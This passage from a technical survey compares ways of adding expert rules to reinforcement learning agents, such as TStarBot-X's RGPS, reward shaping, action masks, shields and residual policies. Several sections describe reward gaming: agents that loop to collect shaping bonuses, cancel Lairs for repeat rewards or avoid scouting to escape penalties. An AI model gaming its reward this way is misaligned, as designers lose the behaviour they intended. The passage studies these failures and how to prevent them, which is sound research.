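where $H$ is the entropy. In unfamiliar states the penalty therefore turns into an ordinary entropy term. This network had clear benefits in 6 of the 11 tasks. RGPS reaches a similar result by much simpler means, since its term is zero outside the critical states.

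One can also ask the expert about the states the learner reaches, as in DAGGER, an older imitation method. Hester and colleagues point out that DAGGER needs an expert who is available throughout training. No person could do this for a league that plays millions of matches, but a rule can replace the expert on the few questions it covers.

### Demonstrations and rules together

The methods ask for different things from the expert and leave different amounts of freedom to the agent:

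| Method | What the expert supplies | Where the extra term acts | What the reward decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reward | Recorded play | Nowhere | Everything |
| KL term to the imitating network | Recorded play | Every state the agent reaches | Nothing entirely |
| DQfD and DAPG | Recorded play | States in the recordings | Choices in all other states |
| Kickstarting | A trained agent | Every state the agent reaches | More as the teacher's weight falls |
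| RGPS | Conditions and the right actions | The agent's states that meet a condition | Choices in all other states |

In the third and fifth rows, "freely" needs a qualification, since what the agent learns in one state also affects its behaviour in others.

Where good recordings exist, the case for using them is very strong, and RGPS does not replace them. An agent as weak as the one AlphaStar's method produced without human data would lose long before a rule about Mutalisks could apply. TStarBot-X's imitation phase took 43 hours on 144 GPUs, plus the work of cleaning up the recorded orders, but RGPS has never been tested without such a phase before it.

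Rules are a useful supplement to imitation. Imitation gives the agent enough general skill to survive until the critical state and to do something sensible with a Lair once it has one. The rule then strengthens a decision that the imitation policy learned too weakly. TStarBot-X combined the two, but in critical states early in the match its distillation term works against the rule. A simple improvement would be to stop distilling the ability wherever a rule applies, but keep distilling the other parts of the action, such as where to put the building.

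## The case for putting the rule into the reward

A reinforcement learning agent can learn a rule if following it earns extra reward. Adding rewards to the task's own is called *reward shaping*. It needs no second loss or teacher distribution, and it lets the agent weigh the rule against everything else. Suppose morphing a Lair in a critical state earns a bonus of 0.05. If the Lair is about as good as the alternatives, the bonus makes it the better choice. If the Lair would lower the expected result by 0.3, the agent still does better without it and can learn not to morph it. The rule term, by contrast, pushes the policy towards the Lair just as hard when the Lair is a mistake.

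A reward also influences earlier decisions. The Lair rule applies only when the agent has the resources to morph a Lair, so an agent that spends everything on Zerglings never triggers the rule term. A bonus for following the rule raises the expected total reward of an agent that saves up, so the policy gradient favours saving too.

### A bonus for obeying the rule

The agent may collect the bonus without doing what the designers wanted. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent that earned extra reward for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward over and over. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and earned a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance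 got worse as training went on.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, so a reward $k$ steps away counts only $\gamma^k$ as much as an immediate one. The direct route takes 38 moves, whose bonuses are worth about 32 in total. Alternating right and left forever earns a bonus on every second move, which is worth $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx50$. The agent therefore earns more by never reaching the goal, unless the reward there exceeds about 27. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) with a goal reward of 1.

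The Lair rule has a similar loophole. StarCraft II lets a player cancel a Lair that is still morphing and get back most of the cost. After a cancellation the rule's condition holds again, so the next order earns another bonus. At 0.05 per order, 40 orders add as much reward as turning a loss into a win.

Paying the bonus only once per match closes this loophole. But as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, a one-time bonus can still change which plan the agent prefers. For example, an agent might win 60% of its matches by attacking early, for an expected result of 0.20, and 58% by waiting for the opponent to morph a Lair and then following the rule, for an expected result of 0.16. The bonus raises the second figure to 0.21, so the agent learns to wait even though it wins less often that way.

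A penalty for breaking the rule distorts play in the opposite direction. The rule's condition holds only once the agent has seen the enemy's Lair, so the agent can escape the penalty by not scouting. The rule term is part of the loss but not of the total reward, so it gives the agent no incentive to seek out critical states or avoid them.

In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, Reid (2020) tried both penalties and bonuses with a teacher that covers every state. In a small grid game, a hunter loses one point per step until it catches a randomly moving prey. A further penalty of 10 for every departure from the teacher's choice sped up learning at first, but the hunter then levelled off below an agent that had learned without advice. Reid suspects that the hunter was also penalised for departures that were improvements. Penalising only the action the teacher rated worst gave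 a smaller speed-up and did less damage. When Reid also added a bonus for agreeing with the teacher, the hunter barely learned the game, perhaps because it kept returning to positions where it had earned the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids all of these distortions. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

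$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back.

The proof that this is harmless takes one line. Over an episode with states $s_0,\dots,s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

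The terms in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero in all final states, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent does not control where it starts. Shaping therefore shifts the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, as long as $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded.

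Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the task's reward, no other change of this kind is safe in every task, although it may be safe in a particular one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews later extensions, including one to several agents that learn at once. In that setting, potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, which is reassuring for its use in a league.

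For the Lair rule, the potential could be 0.1 while the agent owns a finished Lair and zero otherwise. TStarBot-X does not discount rewards ($\gamma=1$), so the agent gains 0.1 when it completes a Lair and loses 0.1 if the enemy destroys it. If the Lair survives, the agent loses the 0.1 when the match ends. These rewards add up to zero in every case, and the agent earns nothing by cancelling unfinished Lairs.

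The deduction at the end is easy to forget. Without it, every match that ends with a Lair receives an extra 0.1 in reward, and the potential becomes a bonus again. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the program must also make this deduction when it cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps.

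A second problem comes from discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action that raises the potential from 1 to 1.005 earns a reward of $0.99\times1.005-1\approx-0.005$, which penalizes an improvement. Any potential that varies continuously has this problem for small enough steps. TStarBot-X would avoid it because its rewards are undiscounted.

### What the guarantee costs

The telescoping sum holds from any state onwards, so shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action $a$ and lowers $V(s)$ by the same amount. Their difference, the advantage, therefore does not change. A policy gradient with exact advantages would make the same updates with or without the potential.

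A potential can thus speed up learning only while the agent's value estimates are inaccurate. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning. This method keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and, after each step, corrects one entry by a fraction of its error. Writing $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$, the error with shaping is

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\;=\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')-Q'(s,a).$$

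The right-hand side is the error of an agent that gets no shaping rewards but whose table started higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, the two agents make the same corrections throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual exploration rules, which depend only on differences between the actions' estimated values. A potential of 0.1 on owning a Lair therefore has the same effect as initially estimating that positions with a Lair are worth 0.1 more.

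Such an estimate can save a lot of time, because the first completed Lair immediately raises the estimated value of the action that led to it. Without shaping, the agent would have to wait for match results. But in the critical state, before the agent has morphed anything, the initial estimate is the same for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to try the Lair.

Reward shaping can fail even with an ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Every best action then earns a shaping reward of exactly zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent should be able to identify the best action from the shaping reward alone. It learned the route quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. At 1, every action the agent tries turns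 out worse than its initial estimate, so it has to test every action in every state. At −1, the first action it tries can look better than the rest, and it keeps repeating that action. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of all non-final states, which helps when designers can't easily set the initial estimates, as with a neural network.

Designing the potential also takes care. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, warn that a poorly designed one can hinder training, and they use the agent's current value estimates as the potential instead. This avoids the design work but gives an expert no way to teach the policy a rule about Lairs.

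Exact advantages can also mislead an agent. Building a Lair has a slightly negative advantage, about −0.01 in the earlier example, if the agent doesn't yet follow it with a Hydralisk Den and Hydralisks. A potential doesn't change this advantage, but a bonus of 0.1 raises it to +0.09, so the agent builds Lairs and practises the next steps. A potential is guaranteed to preserve which policy is best, but an agent stuck with a poor policy may temporarily need an incentive to act against its own advantages.

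### The Lair rule in three forms

The earlier example, in which the policy morphs the Lair with a probability of $p=0.001$ and the Lair is worth 0.2, allows a direct comparison. Time is in the same units as before, and a bonus simply adds to the 0.2:

| What the agent learns from | Average push on the Lair's score | Time until $p=0.5$ | Best policy sure to stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match result alone | 0.0002 | 2,530 | Yes |
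| With a potential of 0.1 and exact advantages | 0.0002 | 2,530 | Yes |
| With a bonus of 0.1 | 0.0003 | 1,690 | No |
| With a bonus of 1 | 0.0012 | 420 | No |
| Rule term alone, weight 1 | 0.999 | 4 | No |

While the value network has not yet learned about the deduction at the end of the match, the potential acts roughly like the bonus of 0.1, which is the most it can contribute here. Even a bonus of 1, which is as large as the difference between a draw and a win, leaves the agent about a hundred times slower than the rule term does.

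The agent can learn from a reward only after trying an action, and it hardly ever tries the Lair. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) likewise notes that reward shaping in general can evaluate an action only after the agent has taken it. The rule term needs no trial because its gradient comes from the policy's probabilities alone.

The two are more closely related than they look. A bonus $b$ for the Lair pushes its score up by $p(1-p)\,b$ on average, and the rule term pushes it up by $\lambda(1-p)$. These are equal when

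$$b=\frac{\lambda}{p}.$$

The pushes on all other scores then match too. Within the critical state, the rule term therefore acts like a bonus that grows as the action becomes rarer. With a weight of 1, the bonus starts at 1,000 when $p=0.001$ and shrinks to 1 as the agent learns the rule. No designer would add a reward of 1,000 to a game where winning is worth 1, because the agent would reorganise its whole play around collecting it. The rule term can act like a bonus this large because it has no direct effect on decisions outside the critical state.

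If the agent already morphs the Lair in 10% of critical states, the reward alone needs 33 units of time, the reward with a bonus of 0.1 needs 22, and the rule term needs 1.5. This difference in speed may matter less than being able to weigh the rule against the match result, which the bonus allows.

A potential is also easier to tune than a bonus. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards than ordinary shaping, though it brought only marginal gains in learning speed.

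### Advice about actions

To make an untried action attractive, the potential has to depend on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed this extension in 2003:

$$F(s,a,s',a')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).$$

The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between the actions available in $s$, so the shaped values alone would favour the wrong actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back and pick the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$. Suppose that the potential is 0.1 for morphing a Lair in critical states and zero otherwise, and that all estimates start at zero. The agent then prefers the Lair on its first visit to a critical state. This preference comes entirely from the potential added when the agent chooses an action, not from the reward. Bahrpeyma therefore concludes that advice about actions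 is sound only if it changes how the agent selects them.

Advice can also be awkward to express in this form. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who recommends the same action in two states and assigns both a potential of 1. If one state follows the other and there is no discounting, the agent receives $1-1=0$ for following the advice, so the information is lost.

Their solution was to let the expert specify an ordinary bonus and have the program learn a matching potential during training. They showed that the resulting shaping reward equals the bonus on average once the potential has settled, and they claimed that the best policy stays the same. The agent now learned faster than without advice on the grid where the plain bonus had trapped it. But a shaping reward that equals the bonus on average changes the value of each action by as much as the bonus would, so it can also change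 the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The agent has to add back the current potential, but Harutyunyan and colleagues had used its initial value of zero, so they added nothing. On a two-by-two grid, with advice to move away from the goal, the original method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The corrected version did, but when the advice was good it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues' own method leaves the reward alone and makes the agent favor the advised actions when it chooses, with this preference fading to zero during training.

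Action-dependent bonuses can also stay in the reward if the program corrects them during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever it would make an inferior action look best. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections had lost it. However, the estimates behind the correction would be poor for an action the agent has hardly ever taken, such as morphing a Lair.

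### Shaped rewards in TStarBot-X

TStarBot-X itself combines shaped rewards with RGPS. In many training matches, the agent earns rewards for keeping its build order, units and upgrades close to those in a recorded human match. Han and colleagues adopted these rewards from AlphaStar and activated each with probability 0.25 for the main agent.

The added rewards are meant to keep the agent practising a variety of human strategies, including some that win less often. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it would give the agent no lasting reason to do this. The added rewards also suit a strategy that spans the whole match, because the agent earns some reward even when it only partly matches the recording.

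Rewards that encode a rule work much less well for a single step that the agent rarely takes, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested AlphaStar's build-order reward on rarely executed build orders.

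## The case for applying the rule when the agent acts

A loss can only make an agent likely to follow a rule. That may not be enough if the agent must never break the rule, for example because it keeps a robot arm away from people. If the rule applies at 500 steps of an episode and the policy follows it with probability 0.99 each time, the agent completes only 0.7% of its episodes without a violation. To complete 99% without a violation, it can break the rule no more than once in 50,000 steps.

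The rule term in RGPS brings the policy to that level very slowly, because its gradient shrinks as the policy gets closer to always following the rule. In the earlier two-action example, it takes 4 units of time to raise the probability of the correct action to one half, but about 25,000 more to reduce failures to one in 50,000. Always taking the most probable action would help, but the agent would still fail wherever the network gives a wrong action the highest probability. A filter between the policy and the environment enforces the rule from the first step, without training.

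A filter is also easier to change. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that methods which build a specification into training must be rerun whenever the objectives change, while a filter treats the policy as a black box. Changing an RGPS rule at the end of TStarBot-X's 57-day run would have required more training, but a new filter would have taken effect in the next match.

### Masking forbidden actions

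The simplest filter is a mask. It replaces the network's score for every forbidden action with a huge negative number, so the softmax gives those actions a probability of practically zero. TStarBot-X masks orders that the game does not allow.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions that all have the same score. The agent takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The policy gradient changes the scores as follows, depending on whether action 3 is masked:

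| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with action 3 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in score | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked update is provably the exact policy gradient of the masked policy, because in any given state the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls masking the most important addition to its agents for a small strategy game.

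The drawback of masking is that a masked action's score receives no gradient (the zero in the last row), so the network never learns from that state that the action is bad.

This problem is worse for a rule that requires an action. To enforce "morph a Lair", the mask has to remove every other order. The agent then morphs a Lair in every critical state from the first match onwards, which gives it plenty of practice with the Hydralisk Den and the Hydralisks that should follow. But the only remaining order has a probability of 1 whatever its score, so the gradient on the choice of order is zero. No amount of training with this mask makes the agent more likely to choose the Lair without it, except through what it learns in other states.

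### Shields that plan ahead

A mask of this kind checks only the present state, and by the time it forbids an action it may be too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper's *shield* is a filter that a program computes in advance from a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

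One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

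The program computes the number 93 by treating the problem as a game in which the environment picks any behaviour the model allows and the controller picks the valve setting. It finds all positions from which the controller can stay safe forever, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another such position. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and never forbids an action unnecessarily, given the model. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns.

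The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, like a mask, or let the agent choose first and replace the choice only if it is unsafe. With replacement, training can either punish the action the agent originally chose or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the agent no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with punishment the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

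A shield could in principle improve on RGPS for the Lair rule, but nobody could compute it in practice. With a deadline, such as "start a Lair within 20 seconds of seeing the enemy's", the shield would stop the agent from spending all its resources on Zerglings beforehand. However, the guarantee has to hold against everything the opponent might do, including killing all the workers, and no strategy can guarantee a Lair then. A more optimistic model would make the computation possible, but Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds once the environment does something the model rules out.

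### Choosing between the policy and an expert

Masks and shields always overrule the policy. A gentler arrangement asks an expert controller for an action at every step and compares it with the policy's own. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), a critic network estimates the value of both, and the agent executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{policy}}, & Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})>Q(s,a_{\text{expert}}),\\ a_{\text{expert}}, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

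The program stores the executed action with its result, and the critic learns from both. If the expert's advice turns out badly, the critic lowers the advice's estimated value and the agent stops following it.

The critic is the weak point of this selection method. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same method, with a policy copied from demonstrations as the expert. Its agent picked the expert's actions less often early in training than a little later. The critic starts with random estimates, and the learning policy easily finds actions whose estimates are too high. Those errors are corrected once the agent tries the actions. Estimates that are too low last longer, because the agent doesn't execute those actions and so gets no evidence to correct them. The paper's method therefore includes the demonstrations in the critic's training data from the start. An expert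 who supplies only the sentence "morph a Lair" provides no such data.

TStarBot-X would also need another network for this, since its value network rates positions, not actions. According to *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the method to teams, the expert's action never enters the policy's loss. The finished agent needs the expert and the critic as well as the policy.

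### Adding a correction to a controller

In robotics, actions are usually numbers, such as the distance to move a gripper, so a program can add two of them together. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, start from a controller $\pi_0$ and train a network $f_\theta$ to correct it:

$$\pi_\theta(s)=\pi_0(s)+f_\theta(s).$$

The controller does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient and can be any program, including a list of if-statements. The last layer of the network starts at zero, so the agent initially behaves exactly like the controller. Silver and colleagues train the critic alone at first, because a poor critic could ruin a good controller.

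Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, tested the same idea on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The hand-designed controller moved the arm well but could not handle contact between the blocks. When the blocks were aligned, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, both alone and with a learned correction. When they were tilted, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with the correction, which took less than three hours to learn.

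*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces this method back to 1988. *Residual MPC* (2025) applies it to walking robots, and *Res-HIL* (2026) has people step in to show the correction wherever the controller fails. However, the method does not strictly enforce the rule, since a large enough correction can cancel the controller completely. Some versions limit the size of the correction, which keeps the agent close to the controller even where the controller is wrong.

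Since a Lair and a Zergling can't be added together, the program can adjust their scores instead. If it adds 7 to the Lair's score in every critical state, a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.52. If the Lair is worth 0.2, the reward's push on its score rises from 0.0002 to 0.05. The agent now tries the Lair often enough to learn from the results, and it can still learn from the reward to go against the rule. However, the agent comes to rely on the bonus. If it morphs the Lair 99% of the time with the extra 7 points, suddenly removing them lowers that to 8%. Fading them out gradually, as Behboudian and colleagues do with their advice, gives the agent time to make up the difference by learning from the reward.

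### Rules taken from the policy itself

All these methods need somebody to supply the rule or the controller. LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, gets most of the knowledge from the trained policy, in three steps:

1. **Mining.** The program records 600 episodes and looks for short rules that describe what the policy does or avoids, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". It keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.
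2. **Generalising.** A person states how situations are related, for instance that the game works the same way after a quarter turn. The program then derives the matching rules for east, south and west.
3. **Enforcing.** If exactly one rule demands an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the program blocks the actions that the rules forbid and the agent takes the best of the rest.

The program tests each family of rules separately and combines those that raise the reward. The idea is that a policy may have learned the right behaviour in one situation and missed it in the mirror image. The tests covered six levels of PAC-Man and five driving tasks, with five trained policies for each. These are the average rewards:

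| Environment | Original policy | Trained twice as long | With enforced rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 | 24% |
| Small, no capsules | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 | 41% |
| PAC-Man, medium | 1,339.6 | 1,371.4 | 1,601.1 | 20% |
| Medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1,050.2 | 25% |
| PAC-Man, original | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | 27% |
| Original, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | 52% |
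| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 165% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 21% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 115% |

The PAC-Man results are more convincing because longer training barely helped there and randomly generated rules rarely did. In both highway tasks and in merging, random rules improved the policy more often than the generalised ones. Those policies probably had so much room for improvement that many kinds of interference helped, so the 303% gain is weak evidence of the rules' quality. The gain at the intersection is small enough to be due to chance.

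LEGIBLE never changes the network, so the improvement lasts only as long as the program keeps enforcing the rules. Its developers plan to transfer the improvements into the policy so that enforcement becomes unnecessary.

### What enforcement does not teach

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2023), in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, have already combined applying rules when the agent acts with a divergence loss. Their agent works out rules from its own deaths, such as not walking right in *Super Mario Bros* when an enemy is there, and replaces each forbidden action with a random safe one. They observe that blocking an action does not stop the agent from taking it once the block is removed. Huang and Ontañón's agents retained some useful behaviour without their mask, but on the largest map their average reward fell from 40 to about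 17.

Nikonova and colleagues therefore add a KL loss. Its teacher is an older copy of the policy, changed so that forbidden actions have zero probability and all the probability is divided among the safe ones. They write the divergence with the student as the first argument, which makes it infinite whenever the student gives a forbidden action any probability. A working version needs to put the teacher first or smooth the target. The agent that combined the loss with blocking of forbidden actions adapted to changed game levels much faster than agents without rules, but the experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

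Replacing actions does not make up for the missing loss in an agent like TStarBot-X, because V-trace scales down the updates for actions that the policy itself was unlikely to take. If the policy gives the Lair a probability of 0.001 and a filter forces it, the update to the Lair's score is at most about 0.0002, the same as without the filter.

RGPS needs the rule only during training. The finished agent is a single network that doesn't need the rule's condition during a match, which helps when the condition is slow to compute or depends on a person's judgement. A filter needs the condition at every step, and any mistake in the condition immediately causes a wrong action. If a forced Lair lowers the expected result by 0.3 in some situation, the agent loses that 0.3 every time the situation occurs, however long it trains.

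An RGPS agent can learn to depart from the rule, but only under some settings. With two actions and a rule weight of $\lambda$, the pushes from the rule and the reward balance when the agent follows the rule with probability $p=\lambda/0.3$. With a weight of 0.1, the agent follows the bad rule a third of the time, but with a weight of 0.3 or more it ends up always following it, as if a filter had forced it to. It can stop following the rule entirely only after the program switches the rule term off.

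Enforcement is therefore better for rules that always hold, such as which orders the game accepts. "Morph a Lair once the opponent has done so" is good advice with exceptions, and a filter would apply it even in those cases.

### Rules inside the network

A compromise is to build the rules into the network and let training revise them. *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2019) converts an expert's decision tree into a network called a ProLoNet. Each question in the tree becomes a unit, $\sigma[\alpha(w\cdot x-c)]$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For "is the cart right of centre?", the weights $w$ select the cart's position and the threshold $c$ is 0. If the cart is 2 units to the right and $\alpha = 1$, the unit outputs 0.88, or "mostly yes". The agent follows the expert's tree from the start, and the policy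 gradient then adjusts the weights, the thresholds and the recommended actions.

In StarCraft II, with a simplified interface of 44 actions, the ProLoNet won 11–14% of its games against the built-in opponents before any training. After training, it won every game against the two easiest levels, 82% against Medium and 26% against Hard. No other agent won a single game, not even one first trained to imitate the decision tree that was written into the ProLoNet's weights. Imitation training had evidently failed to reproduce even the tree's modest ability, so writing the rules directly into the weights had an advantage here.

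Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *KoGuN*, require less of the expert, whose rules can be vague and cover only some states. A rule such as "If the pole leans far to the right, push right" applies to a degree between 0 and 1, and training can change how much each rule counts. A second network takes the rules' recommendations as input and refines them, and the agent acts on a weighted sum of the original and refined recommendations. The rules' weight in that sum falls from 0.7 to 0.1 during training. The finished agent therefore still uses the rules, both in the sum and as input to the second network, though training has adapted them to the task.

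Both methods determine part of the network's design, and a ProLoNet also needs inputs that an expert can name, such as a position or a count of units. RGPS changes only the loss, so it works with any network that outputs action probabilities.

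## Comparisons made under the same conditions

Most results so far come from projects that each tested one way of using advice against an agent without advice, on their own task. They show that every way can work, but not which works best. To rank them, a study has to keep the task, the learning algorithm and the source of advice fixed, and change only where the advice enters. A few studies have done this, most since 2025.

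### One teacher, four routes

Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, used CybORG, a simulator in which an agent defends a small computer network against an intruder. All their agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. The teacher was another PPO agent that had trained for only 100 episodes, so that its students would have room to overtake it. It recommended one action in every state, and the students received the recommendation in one of four ways:

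| Where the advice entered | What the program did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Added $-\log\pi_\theta$ of the recommended action to the policy's loss | Reached the teacher's level by about episode 20 |
| Choice of action | Blocked all other actions at first, then gradually allowed them | Started at a reward of about 50, then dipped to about 40 |
| Reward | Paid 2.5 extra for the recommended action and 1 for another action on the same machine | No noticeable gain |
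| Input | Gave the network the recommendation as an extra feature | No noticeable gain |

The results are averages over 10 runs of 500 episodes each. The unguided agent needed about 110 episodes to reach the teacher's level, and by about episode 180 it had caught up with the agents trained with the divergence loss. The loss sped up learning but did not improve the final policy.

The ranking is consistent with the earlier comparison of gradients, in which the policy learned a rare action far faster from the rule term than from a bonus. The dip after masking is also unsurprising because a student that can take only one action gets little practice in choosing it. A looser mask, which allowed any action on the recommended machine, started lower but dipped less.

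Two details make the loss look better than it was. First, the students that learned from it also had a slightly stronger entropy term for a while, meant to help them explore beyond the teacher's advice, and the other students did not. Second, the 20 episodes leave out the 100 used to train the teacher. With those included, the guided agent needed about 120 episodes to reach a level that the unguided agent reached in 110. A hand-written rule needs no training, so the loss would save time with such a rule if it worked as quickly.

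### A language model as the teacher

In a follow-up, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) combined the routes in pairs. With masking and the loss, the agent's performance started high and did not dip. With masking and the extra input, it started just as high but fell below that of the unguided agent once the mask was removed. Both pairs included the mask, so the loss is probably why the first agent kept the behavior the mask had forced.

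They then replaced the trained teacher with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on cybersecurity texts. It scored 45.5 points on 100 test questions about which action to take, with half points for partly correct answers. Its advice had full strength for 32 episodes, then faded to zero by episode 64.

At first the loss used only the model's single recommended action, which made the students overconfident. After 80 episodes of learning from the advice alone, a student gave its most likely action a probability of 99.96%, compared with 54.86% for an agent that had learned from reward for 10,000 episodes. The guided agents' results also varied widely from run to run later in training, mainly between episodes 5,200 and 6,600. Tholl and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence was the cause.

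They therefore extracted a full distribution over actions from the language model's word probabilities and used a KL divergence as the loss. Just after the guidance ended, the average reward was about 68, versus 59 for the single-action version. The unguided agent needed about 4,500 more episodes to reach a good policy, though it ended at a similar level. Part of the gain may come from a change in how actions were chosen during the masking phase, when the new version sampled from the teacher's distribution and the old one always took the top recommendation.

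This is a warning about one-hot targets that apply everywhere. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from fuller targets in mathematical reasoning, so the problem may depend on the task. RGPS is less exposed to this problem because its rules can make the policy overconfident only in critical states and in states that the network treats as similar. Label smoothing also limits overconfidence in those states.

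### Tasks where shaping helps

The bonus for obeying the teacher did not help in CybORG, but that result does not hold for reward shaping in general. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) recommends a closer comparison of shaping with masking, and Syed (2026) provides one in *The Mechanism Matters*. In Syed's main tasks, an agent in a small grid world must find a key, open a door and reach a goal or an object. It receives a reward only at the end.

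The advice consists of simple facts, such as that a key opens a door. The program used the same facts to add input features, to mask pointless attempts at picking up or operating things, or to define a potential that rises when the agent picks up the key, opens the door or sees the goal. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, so an agent gets a high score by learning both early and well. Each is an average over ten runs with PPO:

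| Task | No advice | Input features | Potential | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5×5 grid | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Key and door, 6×6 grid | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Key, door and object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

In two further tasks without keys or doors, the advice made little difference.

The potential probably helped because it rewarded steps in a chain that otherwise earns nothing until the end. CybORG already gives frequent feedback, so a bonus can add less. The masks also differed, since Syed's removed useless actions and let the agent choose among the rest, while the strictest mask in CybORG left only one action.

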